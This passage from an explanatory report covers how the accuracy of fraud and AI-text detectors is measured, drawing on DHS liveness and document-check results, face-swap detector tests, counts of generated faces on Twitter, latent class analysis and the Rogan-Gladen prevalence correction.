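DHS kept the names secret, but vendors may identify themselves. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) describes the company's product as the only one of the 18 to accept no attacks, which matches the last row. Zero is a good result, but it should be quoted with the 6% beside it. An earlier DHS round involved more than 1,200 attacks. Even if a system had stopped 1,200 out of 1,200, the upper bound on its attack acceptance rate would be 0.25%, and the true bound would be higher because repeated attempts with the same mask are hardly independent.

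The document checks did worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only two of seven systems met the threshold for forgeries. One system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes, so it accepted fakes more than three times as often as genuine documents. According to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a vendor's account of the same tests, nearly half the systems did no better than chance.

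The measured accuracy of the third check, matching the selfie to the document, depends most on which impostors the test uses. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system made about 11 times as many false matches when the two people were demographically similar. A false match rate measured on random strangers therefore understates the risk from a fraudster who picks a victim of the same age, sex and race. The FBI's fingerprint study dealt with this problem by searching for lookalike prints.

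### From the laboratory to people's own phones

Test conditions also change the false positive rate. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on selfies of 634 paid volunteers, taken on three phone models. The vendors had set their systems to refuse 1% of genuine people. A system passed if it refused fewer than 3% of them on its worst phone.

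Seven of the nine systems passed in office light with a member of staff guiding the volunteer, four passed when an app took the picture without help, and only one passed in low light. One system refused nobody in office light on any phone, but in low light it refused 66% of people on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model and estimated that a typical system refuses 1.4% of people in office light, 2.8% with the app and 5.4% in low light. They point out that an operator whose customers complain may loosen the threshold, and the system will then miss more attacks in good light too.

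In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested complete products in people's own surroundings. Working with them, the US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people to photograph their documents and themselves using five vendors' products in random order. The products rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average rate.

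These rates are much higher than the laboratory ones partly because any step can cause a refusal. Three independent checks that each wrongly refuse 5% of people together refuse 14%. Some of the refusals may also have been correct, since the agency found participants partly through social media and survey panels, and the study counts everyone who took part as genuine. Impostors are unlikely to account for much of a 53% refusal rate, but a few would matter at 10%. The results also leave out people who gave up partway for technical or personal reasons, which may make the rates too low.

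None of these tests covers images that an attacker feeds directly into the video stream, bypassing the camera, which is an obvious way to use a generated face. ISO/IEC is writing a separate standard for these attacks, with *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) as its first working draft. Until testers apply something like it, a low APCER is evidence only about printouts, screens and masks.

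### Sumsub's test of face-swap detectors

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) describes a test that comes closer to this threat. Pirogov and Artemev work for Sumsub, a company that sells identity verification. They used two face-swapping programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, to make more than 500,000 fake images from three public photo collections, and ran six open-source detectors on the fakes and the originals.

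| Detector | AUC on SimSwap | AUC on Inswapper | AUC on SimSwap after shrinking the fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| MAT | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| CADDM | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| RECCE | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| M2TR | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| FaceForensics++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Three of the six detectors did little better than guessing. MAT's average combines very different results. On SimSwap fakes, its AUC was 0.99 for one collection of everyday photographs and 0.49 for a collection of celebrity portraits.

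The last column is harder to interpret because Pirogov and Artemev seem to have shrunk or compressed only the fakes, to imitate fraudsters who degrade an image to hide the traces of a swap. The detectors could then respond to image quality instead of forgery. Pirogov and Artemev suggest that compression gave some detectors a signal for calling the images fake, and MAT's AUC on the everyday photographs rose to 1.00 after compression. In a bank's queue, genuine selfies are also small and compressed. SBI's AUC of 0.39, which means that it usually scored a shrunken fake below a real photograph, may therefore overstate how much shrinking hurts detection in practice, and MAT's improvement probably doesn't reflect better detection of forgeries.

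As a vendor, Sumsub benefits if free detectors look weak, and it tested neither its own product nor any competitor's. But it published its code and images, so others can check the results. The photographs are not selfies taken for identity checks. Pirogov and Artemev say no public collection of those exists. That is understandable given what such pictures reveal about people, but it means outsiders can't run the most important test.

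### Counting generated faces on Twitter

Researchers have counted generated faces on Twitter profiles. Fewer than one profile in a thousand had such a face, so even a very accurate detector would have flagged mostly real people. Two teams dealt with this problem differently.

| | Yang and colleagues | Ricker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 254,275 accounts, one day in June 2023 | 14,989,385 profile images, nine days in March 2023 |
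| First step | Position of the eyes | Classifier trained for the purpose |
| Images flagged | 1,181 | 7,723 |
| Checks by eye | All flagged images | The 1,000 highest scores in a random tenth |
| Estimated prevalence | 0.021% to 0.044%, as a lower bound | 0.052% |

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, detected faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that puts the eyes in the same place in every portrait. Their program flagged profile photos whose eyes were close to that place. It caught 99.4% of the 1,420 accounts with GAN faces that they had already collected. It also flagged 0.46% of a random sample of accounts, most of them real people whose photos happened to be centred the same way.

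Two of the researchers then judged all 1,181 flagged images. Both considered 54 of them highly likely to be generated, and both considered 113 at least likely. By these judgments, only 5% to 10% of the flags were right, and the raw share flagged would have overstated the prevalence by a factor of 10 to 22. Automated screening followed by careful checking works well here because there were few enough flags to check. The checking could find false positives but not missed fakes, since nobody looked at the accounts that the program passed.

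Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, had 60 times as many images and needed a detector accurate enough to count fake faces without a person checking every image it flagged. Existing detectors were not accurate enough on Twitter's compressed images. One had an AUC of 1.00 on the original files and 0.92 after Twitter had processed them. The team therefore uploaded 10,000 faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist to Twitter, downloaded them again and trained a classifier on the downloaded images. For real faces, they used public photographs that they had passed through Twitter in the same way, plus the profile pictures of the most-followed accounts, assuming that famous users rarely use a fake face.

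The researchers needed hand-labelled images from the actual sample to choose a threshold and estimate errors. Checking images at random was impractical, because 10,000 random images would contain about five fakes. Instead, they took the 1,000 highest-scoring images from a random tenth of the collection and labelled 725 as fake, 185 as real and 90 as unsure. They used half of the images with definite labels to set the threshold, at 0.99, and the other half to measure errors. The detector missed 3.0% of the fakes, and 1.4% of its flags were wrong. If the same share of flags was wrong across the whole collection, it made about 108 false flags in 15 million images, or one in 140,000. A false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for a text detector, would have produced about 15,000 false flags and half as many true ones.

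The 1.4% leaves out the 90 unsure images, which are probably the hardest. The published figures allow a rough estimate of their effect. A tenth of the 7,723 flags is 772, but the definite images account for only about 713, so some 60 of the unsure images were probably above the threshold. If all of those were real people, about 9% of the flags were wrong. That would lower the prevalence estimate only slightly, from 0.052% to about 0.047%.

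The miss rate is less certain because, as Ricker and colleagues acknowledge, a fake with a low score would never have reached their labellers. In a second test, their classifier missed 2.75% of the 1,420 accounts that Yang and colleagues had collected. The agreement is reassuring, but 1,066 of those accounts belonged to a single coordinated group, and people had found the accounts because something about them looked wrong. On Ricker and colleagues' own images, the eye-position method would have missed 440 generated faces that users had cropped or shifted. That is about 6% of the faces the classifier flagged, compared with 0.6% of Yang and colleagues' collection.

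Sampling error would be minor if the 7,723 flagged accounts were independent, but one network of 1,579 accounts made up a fifth of them. Its operator had created almost all of those accounts in five days in February 2023, so a count in January would have been considerably lower. Both teams also sampled from a live stream of tweets, which over-represents accounts that post a lot. The typical account with a generated face posted less often than other accounts, so both estimates would be somewhat too low as shares of all active accounts.

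Nine months after the count, Twitter had suspended 52% of the flagged accounts and 5% of a comparison group of the same size, so the flags clearly picked out unusual accounts. But the suspension rates don't measure the detector's accuracy, because Twitter suspends accounts for their conduct. If the detector wrongly flagged a spammer with a real photograph and Twitter suspended the account, that would count in the detector's favour.

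Both estimates cover only GAN faces. Ricker and colleagues expected these to be the most common kind in early 2023, when the website gave anyone a new face at each refresh. Faces from newer generators, called diffusion models, don't have the fixed eye position of GAN faces, and Yang and colleagues cite early evidence that methods for catching GAN faces fail on them. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and no comparable count seems to have appeared since.

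## Estimating accuracy from agreement between detectors

Seeding, audits and hand-labelled samples all require knowing the truth about at least some items. An operator that runs several detectors on the same queue can also learn from how often their verdicts agree. If three unrelated detectors flag the same essay, something about the essay probably caused it, most obviously that a machine wrote it. Medical statisticians have used this idea since about 1980 to estimate the accuracy of tests for conditions that no test identifies with certainty.

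In latent class analysis, the analyst assumes that every item belongs to one of two classes that nobody can observe, here synthetic and genuine. The name "latent class" refers to this hidden classification, as Walter and Irwig explain in their 1988 review of the early work. The analyst then looks for the prevalence and error rates that best reproduce the observed verdicts.

The basic version also assumes conditional independence, which means that among items that are all genuine or all synthetic, one detector's errors don't help predict another's. If one detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine texts and another wrongly flags 2%, only 0.1% of genuine texts should be flagged by both. The analyst attributes any agreement beyond that expected by chance to the difference between synthetic and genuine items.

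### Counting unknowns against data

With one detector, the operator has three unknowns and only one measurement, the share of items flagged. A second detector adds two more unknowns, its sensitivity and false positive rate, for a total of five. Each item now falls into one of four groups: flagged by both detectors, by only the first, by only the second, or by neither. The shares of items in these groups add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent.

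*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) gives an example in which two classifiers label 150 items. Both label 40 items positive, only the first labels another 3 positive, only the second labels another 7 positive, and neither labels the remaining 100 positive. It may be that 34% of the items are positive and neither classifier produces false positives, but the first detects only 85% of the positives and the second 93%. Or it may be that 27% are positive and both classifiers detect all of them, with false positive rates of 2.9% for the first and 6.5% for the second. Both explanations reproduce the counts exactly, and so do many others.

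Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible set of parameter values. The model with two tests in one population is not identifiable. In practice, its estimates can depend on where the computer starts its search. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* reports this problem for two laboratory tests on 93 specimens from foot wounds.

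In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that the accuracy of two tests can be estimated without true answers by using both tests in two populations with different prevalences. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) sets out the conditions: each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, and the tests are conditionally independent. The six unknowns (two prevalences and four error rates) can then be estimated from six independent numbers, three from each population's table of results.

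The solution depends on two simple relationships. Write J for a detector's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Between the two populations, a detector's flag rate differs by J times the difference in prevalence. Within one population, the covariance of two detectors is the share of items that both flag minus the product of their flag rates. If their errors are independent and p is the prevalence, then

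covariance of detectors 1 and 2 = p × (1 − p) × J1 × J2.

Dividing each population's covariance by the product of the two detectors' differences in flag rate between the populations cancels J1 and J2. That leaves two equations for the two prevalences, and the error rates follow from the prevalences. The method fails if the prevalences are equal, because the differences are then zero.

For AI detectors, the assumption of equal error rates is harder to defend. A journal could compare its social science and health science submissions, but in Nakajima and Mizuno's test Pangram missed far more rewritten abstracts in health science than in social science. An operator could compare last year's queue with this year's, but people will have changed language models in between.

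A third detector makes a second population unnecessary. Three detectors can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, matching the seven unknowns. K detectors give 2^K − 1 independent numbers and 2K + 1 unknowns, which leaves 2^K − 2K − 2 degrees of freedom for checking the model.

| Detectors | Populations | Unknowns | Independent numbers | Left over as checks |
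|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | too few |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | too few |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 31 | 20 |

### Recovering seven numbers from three detectors

Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 texts are synthetic. Three detectors have sensitivities of 90%, 80% and 70% and false positive rates of 5%, 2% and 10%, and their errors are independent. The operator knows none of this and sees only the counts.

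| Which detectors flagged the text | Texts |
|---|---|
| All three | 10,088 |
| 1 and 2 only | 4,392 |
| 1 and 3 only | 2,912 |
| 2 and 3 only | 1,272 |
| 1 only | 4,608 |
| 2 only | 1,848 |
| 3 only | 7,728 |
| None | 67,152 |

The detectors flag 22%, 17.6% and 22% of the texts. Detectors 1 and 2 both flag 14.48%, so their covariance is 0.1448 − 0.22 × 0.176 = 0.1061. The same calculation gives 0.0816 for detectors 1 and 3 and 0.0749 for detectors 2 and 3. Multiplying the two covariances that involve detector 1 and dividing by the third cancels J2 and J3:

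0.1061 × 0.0816 ÷ 0.0749 = p × (1 − p) × J1² = 0.1156.

This is one number with two unknowns in it, so the operator still needs p. It comes from the third central moment, a measure of how the three detectors vary together. For each text and each detector, take 1 for a flag or 0 for no flag and subtract that detector's flag rate. Multiply the three results, then average over all texts. The average here is 0.0382, and if the errors are independent it equals

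p × (1 − p) × (1 − 2p) × J1 × J2 × J3.

Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels every J and leaves

V = (1 − 2p) ÷ √(p × (1 − p)) = 1.5.

Solving for p gives ½ × (1 − V ÷ √(4 + V²)) = ½ × (1 − 1.5 ÷ 2.5) = 0.20, the true prevalence. J1 is then √(0.1156 ÷ 0.16) = 0.85. Detector 1's sensitivity is its flag rate plus (1 − p) × J1, or 0.22 + 0.68 = 0.90. Its false positive rate is its flag rate minus p × J1, or 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05. The same steps recover the other four rates exactly.

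Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas of this kind because analysts usually get the estimates from an iterative computer search and can't see how the data produce them. They had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence depends only on V. One interpretation is that V measures lopsidedness. When synthetic texts are a small minority, a few texts lie far above the average on all three detectors at once and the rest lie slightly below it. At a prevalence of 50%, the two groups balance and V is zero.

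The counts fit a second solution, in which 80% of the texts are synthetic and each detector flags genuine texts more often than synthetic ones. The operator rules it out by assuming that the detectors do better than chance.

### When two detectors miss the same fakes

Now suppose that detectors 1 and 2 tend to miss the same texts. Their sensitivities and everything else stay the same, but they now miss the same 7% of synthetic texts instead of the 2% that independence would imply, which adds 0.05 to their covariance among synthetic texts. The counts shift a little. For example, the number of texts flagged only by detector 3 rises from 7,728 to 8,428. The operator then repeats the calculation.

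| | True value | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 20% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity, detector 1 | 90% | 90% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity, detector 2 | 80% | 80% | 85.9% |
| Sensitivity, detector 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate, detector 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| False positive rate, detector 2 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| False positive rate, detector 3 | 10% | 10% | 11% |

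The estimates in the last column reproduce the new counts perfectly, so a test of fit would not show that they are wrong. Detector 1 misses one fake in 10, but the operator would believe it misses one in 28.

The operator would see exactly these new counts if 7% of the synthetic texts, about 1,400, came from a new language model whose writing detectors 1 and 2 flag no more often than human writing, while detector 3 catches 70% of it as usual. The calculation would place these 1,400 texts in the genuine class, raising detector 3's apparent false positive rate to 11%. The 96.4% would then be detector 1's sensitivity to the other 93% of synthetic texts. Similarly, the detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on Meta's older models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

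When detectors share false flags, the calculation can count human writing as AI text. Suppose that people wrote all 100,000 texts, but that 1,000 are so formulaic that each detector flags half of them, and that each flags 0.1% of the rest. If the detectors are otherwise independent, the calculation gives an AI-text prevalence of 1%, sensitivities of 50% and false positive rates of 0.1%. The true prevalence is zero, and the true false positive rate is about 0.6%. Adding detectors with the same weakness would not reveal the mistake, because the texts do fall into two classes, formulaic and ordinary prose.

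Shared false flags matter most when fakes are rare. At a prevalence of 0.5%, fakes contribute only 0.0033 to the covariance between detectors 1 and 2. If the two detectors shared extra false flags on one genuine text in 300, their covariance would double.

### Critics of the method

The best-known warning in medicine came from Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. According to a summary on a National Institutes of Health page, they found that the estimated error rates are sensitive to the assumed dependence between tests, and that the data can almost never show which assumption is right. An analyst can therefore fit two models to the same verdicts about equally well and get different error rates.

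Pepe and Janes checked the model on data from three hearing tests on 666 people whose true condition was known. They fitted the model without using the true conditions, then used those conditions to evaluate its estimates.

| Hearing test | Sensitivity, estimated | Sensitivity, true | False positive rate, estimated | False positive rate, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 12.9% | 40.1% |
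| 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 31.2% | 53.7% |

The tests were only a little better than guessing, but they tended to err on the same people, and the model treated that agreement as evidence of accuracy. It gave the 207 people who failed all three tests a 99% chance of hearing impairment, but only 63% of them had it. It estimated that under 1% of the 162 people who passed all three were impaired, when 23% were. Pepe and Janes point out that with three tests, no analysis of the verdicts can detect that the errors are dependent. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they conclude that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are dependent.

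A second objection is that the inferred class may not be the one the user cares about. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, builds on a 1988 result by John Uebersax to show why this usually makes the tests look more accurate than they are. Suppose that, once the inferred class is known, the verdicts give no further information about the truth. Some genuine items will be in the inferred synthetic class, where detectors flag a larger share of items. A detector's actual false positive rate is an average over the genuine items in both inferred classes, so it can't be lower than the rate estimated from the inferred genuine class alone. The same argument applies to misses.

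Spencer's clearest example is a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three differently worded questions. Researchers then checked the answers against university records. The latent class model estimated that graduates hid a bad grade 2%, 45% and 1% of the time on the three questions, but the true rates were 26%, 59% and 25%. A graduate who hides a bad grade in one answer will probably hide it in the others, and the model then counts that graduate as having no bad grade. Similarly, the model counts a well-disguised fake that gets past every detector as genuine, so it underestimates how often the detectors miss fakes.

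Spencer also discusses criminal trials, where the jury's verdict and the verdict the judge would have given serve as two tests of guilt. Gastwirth and Sinclair applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 American burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s, treating the two crimes as the two populations. They estimated that judges would have convicted 0% of innocent defendants, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. Spencer's own model of 271 trials from 2000 and 2001 estimated that judges would have convicted 37% of innocent defendants and that juries convicted 25%. The two studies' estimates are compatible because the first study's data contained almost no information about innocent defendants.

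It is also unclear whether "guilty" in such a model means that the defendant committed the crime or that the evidence proved it. Likewise, the inferred "synthetic" class of essays might be those a chatbot wrote, those it polished, or those that only sound like a chatbot's writing.

### Why detectors tend to share errors

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why medical tests may err on the same patients. The tests may measure the same substance, or they may all depend on how severe the condition is. Text detectors have both problems. Many are classifiers trained on similar collections of human and machine writing, and a lightly edited chatbot essay is probably easier for all of them to detect than a heavily rewritten one.

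Tests of text detectors support this. Together, Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 specialised detectors flagged about half as many human abstracts as they would have if their errors were independent, so they often flagged the same ones. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 30 of the 297 imitations of known authors and GPTZero missed 32. If their misses were unrelated, we would expect both to miss about three of the same passages. But both missed far more of the scientific passages than of the fiction, which alone raises the expected number to about six, even if their errors are independent within each genre.

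When Visokay and colleagues combined several detectors in one model of web pages, they found that the commercial Pangram 4's errors were too closely correlated with Open Pangram's for the two to count as independent readings. They therefore used Pangram 4 only to check the other detectors' error rates.

*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* reports no convincing evidence of correlated errors between laboratory methods for identifying a genetic variant, and argues that conditional independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. The genetic example is probably more favourable to that assumption than anything an AI detector will face, because a person either has the variant or doesn't, whereas texts range from wholly human to wholly machine-made.

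### Ways to make the estimates safer

One response is to choose detectors that fail for different reasons. Evans advises against pairing two classifiers of the same type. Open Pangram and Binoculars, which work on different principles, are a better pair than two versions of Pangram. Lenders may find this easier than publishers do, because an identity-record check and a selfie liveness check are unlikely to fail on the same genuine applicant unless one product uses the other's result.

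*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) extends this advice to labels that language models produce. The analyst can group two models from one company and let their errors depend on each other in any way, as long as there are at least three groups whose errors are independent of one another. People can form one group, even if they are less accurate than the models, provided they can't see the models' answers.

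Egami and Shin also relax the independence assumption, requiring errors to be independent only among items with the same true label and the same recorded features, such as length, style or estimated difficulty. In Epoch AI's case, that would mean modelling science, fiction and blogs separately. This removes dependence caused by genre, but not dependence caused by unrecorded features, such as how carefully a student rewrote the text.

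Another response is to include the dependence in the model. According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, the most common ways are to add a term for each dependent pair of tests or to give each item a hidden quantity, such as severity, that affects all the tests. With three detectors, adding a term for each pair in each class raises the number of unknowns from seven to 13, but the data still provide only seven numbers. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe the result as a model with negative degrees of freedom and no unique estimate. At least five detectors are needed for the data to provide as many numbers as there are unknowns, 31 of each.

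Even then the analyst has to decide which form of dependence to use. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. With four or more detectors, the analyst can check for dependence by comparing sets of three, which should all give the same answer if the detectors' errors are independent. If a fourth detector with independent errors joined the worked example, the estimate of detector 1's sensitivity would be 90% from detectors 1, 3 and 4, but 96.4% from detectors 1, 2 and 3. The difference would reveal the shared misses. But if the 1,400 difficult texts were equally hard for all four detectors, every set of three would give the same wrong answer. Egami and Shin recommend this comparison and warn that passing it doesn't prove independence.

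The simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* are more encouraging about modelling dependence. Allowing for dependence among people with the disease reduced precision very little, even when there was none. Wrongly assuming independence also did much less harm than treating an imperfect test as the truth. This matters to operators who score a new detector against an old one, as the lender in an earlier example did with Social Security records.

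A third response is to add outside knowledge as prior distributions, which describe how plausible each value was before the analyst saw the verdicts. Lawrence Joseph and colleagues introduced this approach in 1995 for diagnostic tests without a perfect reference. It makes an estimate possible even with two detectors and one population. Evans applied it to the 150 items. In earlier labelled tests, the classifiers had sensitivities and specificities between 83% and 93%, so Evans used priors centred on about 83%. The first classifier's estimated sensitivity was 90% and its estimated specificity was 96%. The estimated prevalence was 30%, between the values in the two extreme explanations.

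The data did not distinguish between those explanations, so the estimate depended on the prior. In Evans's scenario, the operator wants a new estimate because the data may have drifted since the earlier tests, but the prior pulls the estimate back towards those tests. The published uncertainty is also too small. Evans gives a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points for the prevalence, but even labelling all 150 items would leave a standard deviation of about 3.7 points.

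The best remedy is probably to find the truth for some items. According to the National Institutes of Health summary of a follow-up paper by Albert and Dodd, having true labels for even a small percentage of items made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

A small audit can show that the model is wrong if it samples the right texts. In the worked example with shared misses, the fitted model implies that 0.8% of the 8,428 texts flagged only by detector 3 are synthetic, but the true share is 11.6% because this group contains most of the fakes that detectors 1 and 2 both missed. If the operator investigated 200 of these texts at random, the auditors would find about 23 fakes, compared with the model's prediction of about two. A random sample of 200 texts from the whole queue would contain only about three fakes that detectors 1 and 2 both missed and about 37 that at least one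 of them caught, which is much weaker evidence against the model.

### Tests on data with known labels

Three recent papers apply these ideas to machine-learning classifiers, using datasets with known true labels for comparison. In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, Slote and Lee (2024) used Hui and Walter's method with two classifiers and two populations. They trained the classifiers on different columns of the data, hoping this would make their errors independent.

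The method did fairly well on 369 breast tumours, which were split into two populations by statistical clustering because the dataset has no natural division. Its 95% intervals contained the true values of all four error rates, but not of either prevalence. In one population, it estimated that 82% of the tumours were malignant, when the true share was 64%.

The second dataset was census records, which the classifiers used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The two populations were women and men. The test set was much larger, at 6,513 people, but the results were worse.

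| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, logistic regression | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| False positive rate, random forest | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| Share missed, logistic regression | 39% | 55% |
| Share missed, random forest | 21% | 48% |

None of the intervals for these four rates contained the true value. The most likely reason is that both classifiers misclassified people with the education and job of a high earner but a modest income, even though the classifiers used different columns. The classifiers may also have had different error rates for women and men. Either way, the method made both classifiers look better than they were, as in the hearing data. A false positive rate that is too low by a factor of seven to nine would mislead anyone deciding whether to accuse a student, though Slote and Lee call the results promising for rough order-of-magnitude estimates. With two classifiers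 and two populations, a goodness-of-fit test can't check conditional independence, because estimating the six unknowns uses all six numbers and leaves none for the test. Slote and Lee write that such a test can easily check it.

Shanmugam and colleagues estimate accuracy from a few true labels and many unlabelled items. Their method models the scores of all the classifiers together, so it doesn't assume that errors are independent. With 20 labels, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which assumes independence, was so far off on one hospital dataset that Shanmugam and colleagues left its result out of their chart to keep the scale readable.

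The advantage over using the labels alone shrank from 5.6-fold with 20 labels to 1.6-fold with 100, so the unlabelled items help most when an operator can check only a few. The method needs labelled and unlabelled items from the same population. A random sample from the queue would meet that condition, but twenty essays from a benchmark or twenty fakes that users happened to report would not.

Egami and Shin (August 2026) aim to use machine-made labels in a later analysis, such as a regression, without bias from the labels' errors. They estimate the error rates from agreement between the labels, then combine the labels so that the errors cancel on average. They tested the method in a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, in which they made the errors independent. With three labels, 94.8% of their 95% intervals contained the true value, compared with 1.8% when they treated a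 majority vote of the same labels as the truth.

They also tested real labels, where they could not make the errors independent. GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama-4 labelled whether each of 1,412 online complaints in China accused prefecture officials of wrongdoing. Experts had labelled the same complaints. They wanted to estimate how strongly an accusation predicted that officials reported the complaint upwards.

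| Method | Estimated effect | 95% intervals that contained the experts' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels on every complaint | −1.04 | – |
| One model's labels, treated as true | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Agreement among the three models | −0.84 | 86% |
| 500 expert labels plus the models' labels | −1.28 | 98% |

Agreement alone did much better than trusting any one model, and somewhat worse than a sample of true labels. Two of the three models came from OpenAI, which goes against Egami and Shin's advice about model families and may explain part of the shortfall. The test also concerns a regression coefficient, so an operator can't assume that agreement would estimate a detector's false positive rate as closely.

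### Can casework reveal error rates?

Three examiners who judged the same prints without consulting each other would produce enough data to estimate all their error rates without any known true answers, provided their judgments were conditionally independent given the truth. PCAST's view that casework cannot reveal how often examiners err, because nobody learns the truth about the cases, is therefore too strong, strictly speaking.

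Estimating accuracy from agreement depends on assuming that examiners' errors are independent. PCAST refused to accept this assumption when the Justice Department proposed multiplying two examiners' error rates. Casework can't test it with only three examiners, and can test it only partly with more. The assumption is even less plausible for real second opinions, because the second examiner often knows the first one's conclusion. When it fails, shared errors tend to make examiners and detectors look more accurate than they are.

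Disagreement is more reliable evidence than agreement, because when two detectors disagree about whether a text is synthetic, one of them is wrong, whatever the reasons for their errors. In the worked example with independent errors, detectors 1 and 2 disagree on 10.6% of the texts, so their overall error rates must add up to at least 10.6%. The true rates are 6.0% and 5.6%, which add up to 11.6%. With shared misses, the detectors disagree less often, so the minimum falls to 8.6%, which is still correct. An operator can therefore reject some accuracy claims using its own queue, without true labels or a model. If two vendors' products are each 99% accurate on the queue, they can disagree on at most 2% of it. If they disagree on 5%, at least one vendor's claim of 99% accuracy is false for that queue.

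## Using human text from before generative AI to correct detection counts

Comparing detectors doesn't reveal a mistake they share about a piece of human writing, but documents from before generative AI can. If a detector flags an essay that a student submitted in 2019, the flag is almost certainly wrong. Benchmark makers take human passages from before ChatGPT for the same reason. Essays this old are known negatives, meaning items certain to be genuine. A university that has kept them can run them all through a detector, and the share flagged is the detector's false positive rate.

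Unlike a benchmark, an archive of text from before generative AI comes from the population the operator wants to study. Old application essays, for example, answer similar prompts and come from similar applicants, and the operator doesn't have to ask for drafts to confirm that a person wrote them.

### The Rogan and Gladen correction

Epidemiologists worked out how to use such a rate long before AI detectors existed. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave the adjustment. It starts from the equation for the share flagged, p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate, and solves it for the prevalence p:

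p = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate).

The top line subtracts the flags the detector would produce if every item were genuine. The bottom line scales up what remains to account for missed items.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of a collection and has a sensitivity of 72%. If its false positive rate is 4.5%, the prevalence of AI text is (10 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or 8.1%. If the false positive rate is 1%, the prevalence is 12.7%. So an analyst who trusted a vendor's figure of 1% when the true rate on this material was 4.5% would overstate the amount of AI text by more than half.

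The formula fails when the sensitivity equals the false positive rate, because the detector then flags synthetic and genuine items equally often and the share flagged doesn't depend on prevalence. It can also give impossible answers. With a false positive rate of 28.5%, flagging the same 10% of items would imply a prevalence of −43%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that this happens when the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share of positives at any prevalence. An impossible answer is a useful warning that the error rates came from the wrong population.

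An archive gives a minimum prevalence even if the detector's sensitivity is unknown. Since sensitivity can't exceed 1, the prevalence must be at least (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate). In the example with a 4.5% false positive rate, the minimum is 5.8%.

The correction needs plenty of known negatives, as an example from Edwards and colleagues shows. In a survey of pregnant participants in East Africa, 12 of 225 people, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found 208 positives among 221 infected people and one positive among 32 uninfected people. With those error rates, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be from zero to about 10%. Roughly four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. An archive of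 human text from before generative AI can supply thousands of known negatives, which nearly eliminates this source of error.

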